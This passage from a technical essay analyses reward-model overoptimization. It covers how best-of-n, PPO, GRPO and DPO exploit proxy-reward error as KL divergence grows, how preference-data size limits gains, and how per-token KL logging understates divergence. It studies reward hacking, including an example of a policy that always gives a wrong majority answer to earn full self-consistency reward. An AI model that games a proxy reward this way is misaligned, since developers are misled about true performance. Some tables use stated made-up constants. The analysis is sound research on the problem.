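If the proxy score is normal under the reference policy, best-of-n should raise it almost in proportion to √KL. In the earlier table, the bound at n = 1,000 was 3.44 standard deviations and the expected maximum was 3.24. At n = 60,000 they are 4.47 and about 4.27. The measured proxy scores were close to this pattern but bent slightly downwards, and Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for them. When they fitted the gold-score formula to the proxy scores, β was much lower than it was for the gold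 scores.

Write α_U and β_U for the proxy's constants and α_V and β_V for the gold score's. Subtracting the best-of-n formulas gives

gap = (α_U − α_V)√KL + (β_V − β_U) KL

Because β_U is much smaller than β_V, the gap contains a positive term linear in KL. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding term is (β_V − β_U) d log d, which grows faster than √KL but more slowly than KL.

The published constants appear only in charts, so the following table uses made-up values of α_U = 1.3, β_U = 0, α_V = 1 and β_V = 0.2:

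| KL | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gap | Gap/√KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

A gap like this rules out the simplest model, in which V and e are jointly normal and the exploited error is exactly proportional to √KL. It does not rule out sub-Gaussian error, because σ√(2K) is only an upper bound, and a curve can bend upwards while staying below it. In the made-up example, σ = 0.66 keeps the bound above the gap everywhere up to 10 nats. The measurements can only give a lower bound on σ.

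Even when proxy error is bounded, the exploited error can grow roughly in proportion to KL. In the earlier example where true reward peaks, the proxy error never exceeds 3. As the proxy-tilted policy's KL rises from 0.15 to 1.59 nats, the exploited error rises from 0.11 to 1.12, staying between 0.65 and 0.73 units per nat. At first, the divergence goes into harmless changes and the exploited error is well below the worst case, but it gets closer as KL grows.

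If the error is sub-gamma, its limit is σ√(2K) + cK, which has the same shape as the fitted gap. With σ = 0.21 and c = 0.2, this limit matches the made-up gap almost exactly. The match is weak evidence about the tail, because only a policy tilted by the error itself attains the exact bound, and best-of-n selects on the proxy. Larger KL budgets would help distinguish sub-gamma from sub-Gaussian error, because the ratio of the gap to √KL must eventually stop growing if the error is sub-Gaussian but can keep growing if it is sub-gamma. Extending the best-of-n curve from 10 to 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt.

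The same reasoning limits how far anyone can extrapolate the gold curve. Gao and colleagues remark that the β term leads to an unbounded loss in the limit, but the loss can stay proportional to KL only if the gold score's left tail is exponential or heavier. If the gold score is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_V, the formula must fail by d = (α + √2 σ_V)/β, which corresponds to a KL of about 146 nats in the made-up example with σ_V = 1.

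### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold score and to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its divergence grows like log n, while each reinforcement learning step moves the policy away from the one the previous step produced. Without a KL penalty, the divergence from the initial policy grew roughly as the square of the number of steps.

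The extra divergence can come from changes that don't affect the proxy score. By the chain rule, KL(π‖π0) is the divergence between the two policies' distributions of proxy scores, plus the average divergence between the policies among responses with the same score. Only the score distribution affects the average proxy reward. Best-of-n selects on the score alone, so the second term is zero when there are no ties. A policy that learns to open every response with a phrase that π0 opens with 1% of the time adds 4.6 nats of divergence, even if the phrase affects neither reward. With 4.6 nats, a policy could instead raise the mean of a normally distributed proxy score by three standard deviations.

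Drift among responses with equal proxy scores can be harmful because their true rewards can differ. A bound on exploited error therefore has to include this drift, which makes the bound looser for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first but reached a higher peak gold score.

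Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how much proxy reward training leaves unclaimed. They compared best-of-n, PPO and GRPO with the largest gain possible at each KL divergence, which they estimated from samples of the reference policy. For reinforcement learning they tried 13 to 15 settings per algorithm and task. The table gives the largest gain within each KL range, and for PPO and GRPO the spread across settings:

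| Task | KL range (nats) | Estimated limit | Best-of-n | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 0 to 9.14 | 2.76 | 2.72 | 1.89 to 2.12 | 0.92 to 2.08 |
| Summaries | 0 to 7.96 | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.175 to 0.282 | 0.011 to 0.214 |

The best GRPO runs reached 77% and 73% of the limit, and the best PPO runs reached 75% and 55%. The two best PPO runs on summaries were so noisy that Monteiro Paes and colleagues left them out of their main comparison.

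All these figures are for the learned reward model that the algorithms were optimizing. No gold model or human judge scored the responses, so the results do not show which method produced better ones. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that reinforcement-learning algorithms need improvement, but an algorithm that came closer to the proxy limit might do so by increasing true reward, exploiting more proxy error, or both.

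Gao and colleagues repeated their PPO runs with various KL penalties. At a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score, so the additional proxy gain was all exploited error. The penalty's only effect on the gold score was to make it settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version, and they do not know why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

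Policy size mattered less than expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The theory does not guarantee this similarity, because the function ψ depends on the reference policy. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, so the result is suggestive at best.

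### Training without a separate reward model

DPO and related methods, which train directly on preference data, overoptimize too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions, each at seven penalty coefficients. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, rather than by a gold score.

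For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak penalties, the best results usually came within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model reached much higher divergences and overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length changed the curves but didn't remove the decline, so verbosity was not the only error the models exploited.

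Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, which is the best-of-n formula plus a constant, fitted about equally well. The win rates came from 256 prompts, which implies a standard error of about three percentage points near 50%, so the data are too noisy to distinguish the two shapes.

The change-of-measure bound applies differently to DPO. If the proxy U is DPO's implied reward, which is the penalty coefficient times the log density ratio, the tuned policy is exactly the reference policy tilted by U, even when training has gone badly. U and its error change with every update, so a developer can't compute ψ for the final error before training. The direct floor on true reward, which depends only on V and π0, still holds.

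The data can also leave the implied reward badly underdetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses and two comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the DPO loss, even if it gives nearly all its probability to the third response, which appears in neither comparison. In their experiments, the implied reward's accuracy in ranking preference pairs had little or no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC.

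### How the peak depends on preference data

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped, but they found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the true gain grows as √min{log M, K} for M comparisons and a KL budget K.

The ceiling in their model, described earlier, combines the change-of-measure bound with a limit on how many responses M comparisons can cover. To show that a policy can come close to it, they compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking of them. If a fraction a of responses suits a given prompt, about a√(2M) of the ranked ones do. The policy draws exp(K) of these at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and returns the highest-ranked one. This costs at most K nats, and the gain is the expected maximum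 of that many normal variables, roughly

σ_V √(2 min{K, log(a√(2M))})

The ceiling is about √2 times this gain when M is very large, but the ratio can be higher for realistic M. For example, it is 1.6 when M = 100,000, a = 0.1 and K is large.

Noisy labels do not change the rate. With such labels, the policy ranks each response by the share of comparisons it wins, and the reward lost through ranking mistakes approaches zero as the number of responses grows.

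In the theorem, expected true reward levels off as the budget grows and does not fall. The theorem's proxy is the average true reward given the comparison data, so expected proxy reward equals expected true reward for every policy that uses only those data. On average, these policies exploit no proxy error, so a larger budget can't hurt. Aouad and colleagues warn that letting K grow faster than log M risks overoptimization. Their warning is reasonable for the proxies that developers actually train, but it does not follow from the theorem.

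Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000, from up to 1,000 prompts. For each proxy they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, which allows best-of-n up to about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold gain at any n. They also reweighted the same responses to approximate the proxy-tilted policy. They then fitted a straight line to the peak gain as a function of √log M and of three alternatives. The table gives R², the share of variation that each line explains, for some of the settings:

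| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilt | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

About a third of the noisy labels differed from the exact ones. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. Each additional gain in true reward therefore requires multiplying the data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

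The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. Over this range the two are almost exact linear functions of each other (R² of about 0.998). The tests favoured √log M for the larger proxies with exact labels but found no significant difference for the smallest proxy. The fits also use only the peak gain, at an n chosen using the gold scores, so they do not test the predicted dependence on K.

A good fit doesn't confirm the mechanism either. In the model, a proxy can't learn about one response from comparisons of others. All the evaluation prompts and responses were new, so taken literally, the model predicts no gain. The proxies did gain, by generalizing from other prompts. The model represents this generalization only loosely, through the fraction a.

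The gold scores were not normally distributed either. On all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the left tail was longer than the right, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. By Lam's small-budget formula, this skew means that average true reward can fall further than it can rise.

### KL in current training

The bound uses the KL divergence of a whole response, in nats, which published accounts of reasoning and agentic training seldom give. *GRPO-λ* (2025) plots the divergence from the reference policy while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trains on mathematics, and describes it as quite stable, though higher than under ordinary GRPO. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) uses an objective that averages the KL estimate over the tokens of each response. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a model for catalytic materials, does the same and calls this average equivalent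 to an estimate of the KL divergence on the sampled sequence. The average is actually that estimate divided by the number of tokens, so a logged value of 0.01 on a 2,000-token response corresponds to 20 nats for the whole response.

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before answering, which makes the conversion important. The following table is a calculation, not a set of measurements:

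| Average KL per token | Tokens | KL per response | Limit for normal error | Probability under π0 of a behaviour this KL can make certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.0σ | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 5 | 3.2σ | 0.007 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 4.5σ | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 14σ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 45σ | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ |

At 100 nats the bound is almost useless. For bounded error, the square-root limit was already uninformative at 2 nats. For normal error, the formula still gives 14σ, but relying on it means assuming that the error stays normal out to events of probability 10⁻⁴⁴. A KL limit this large also permits a policy that always produces a failure too rare under π0 to appear in any feasible number of tests.

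Some developers drop the penalty, as in DAPO. *APO* (2025) reports that a model trained to reason about images and text scored better on a mathematics benchmark for most of training without a KL penalty than with one. Without the penalty, the model also moved further from the reference model and did consistently worse on general benchmarks. If there is no penalty or cap, nothing fixes K in advance, but a developer can measure it afterwards without human labels by sampling responses from the tuned policy and averaging the log density ratio of each whole response.

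*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the KL penalty for long reasoning runs but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate the loss and updates shrink. Each replacement resets the logged divergence to zero, but not the divergence from the original model. If rewards are normally distributed and every phase tilts the policy by the same proxy, the phases' √KL values add up, so eight phases that each log 5 nats end 320 nats from the original model.

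Gao and colleagues assume the same additivity when they estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model during a run. Splitting a total distance d into k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, raises their predicted gold gain by βd log k, where β is their fitted constant. Resetting only the reference policy does not produce this increase, because the old proxy and its errors remain.

A policy can also fully exploit the proxy while its average KL divergence per token stays very small. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without answer keys, where a response is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. Suppose the reference policy reaches a particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. A policy that always gives that wrong answer earns the full proxy reward and is never correct. The average gap between proxy and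 true reward rises by 0.9, from 0.1 to 1. This requires a KL divergence of log(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92 nats, or about 0.0002 nats per token over a 5,000-token response.

The policy that always gives the wrong answer with the smallest KL divergence samples from the reference policy until that answer comes up. Its reasoning and answer still match, and its divergence is the 0.92 nats. The paper argues instead that the KL penalty favours changing only the final answer, since changing all the reasoning would increase the divergence more. But changing only the answer means contradicting the reasoning 60% of the time, and if the reference policy does that with probability 0.001, the divergence is about 4.1 nats.
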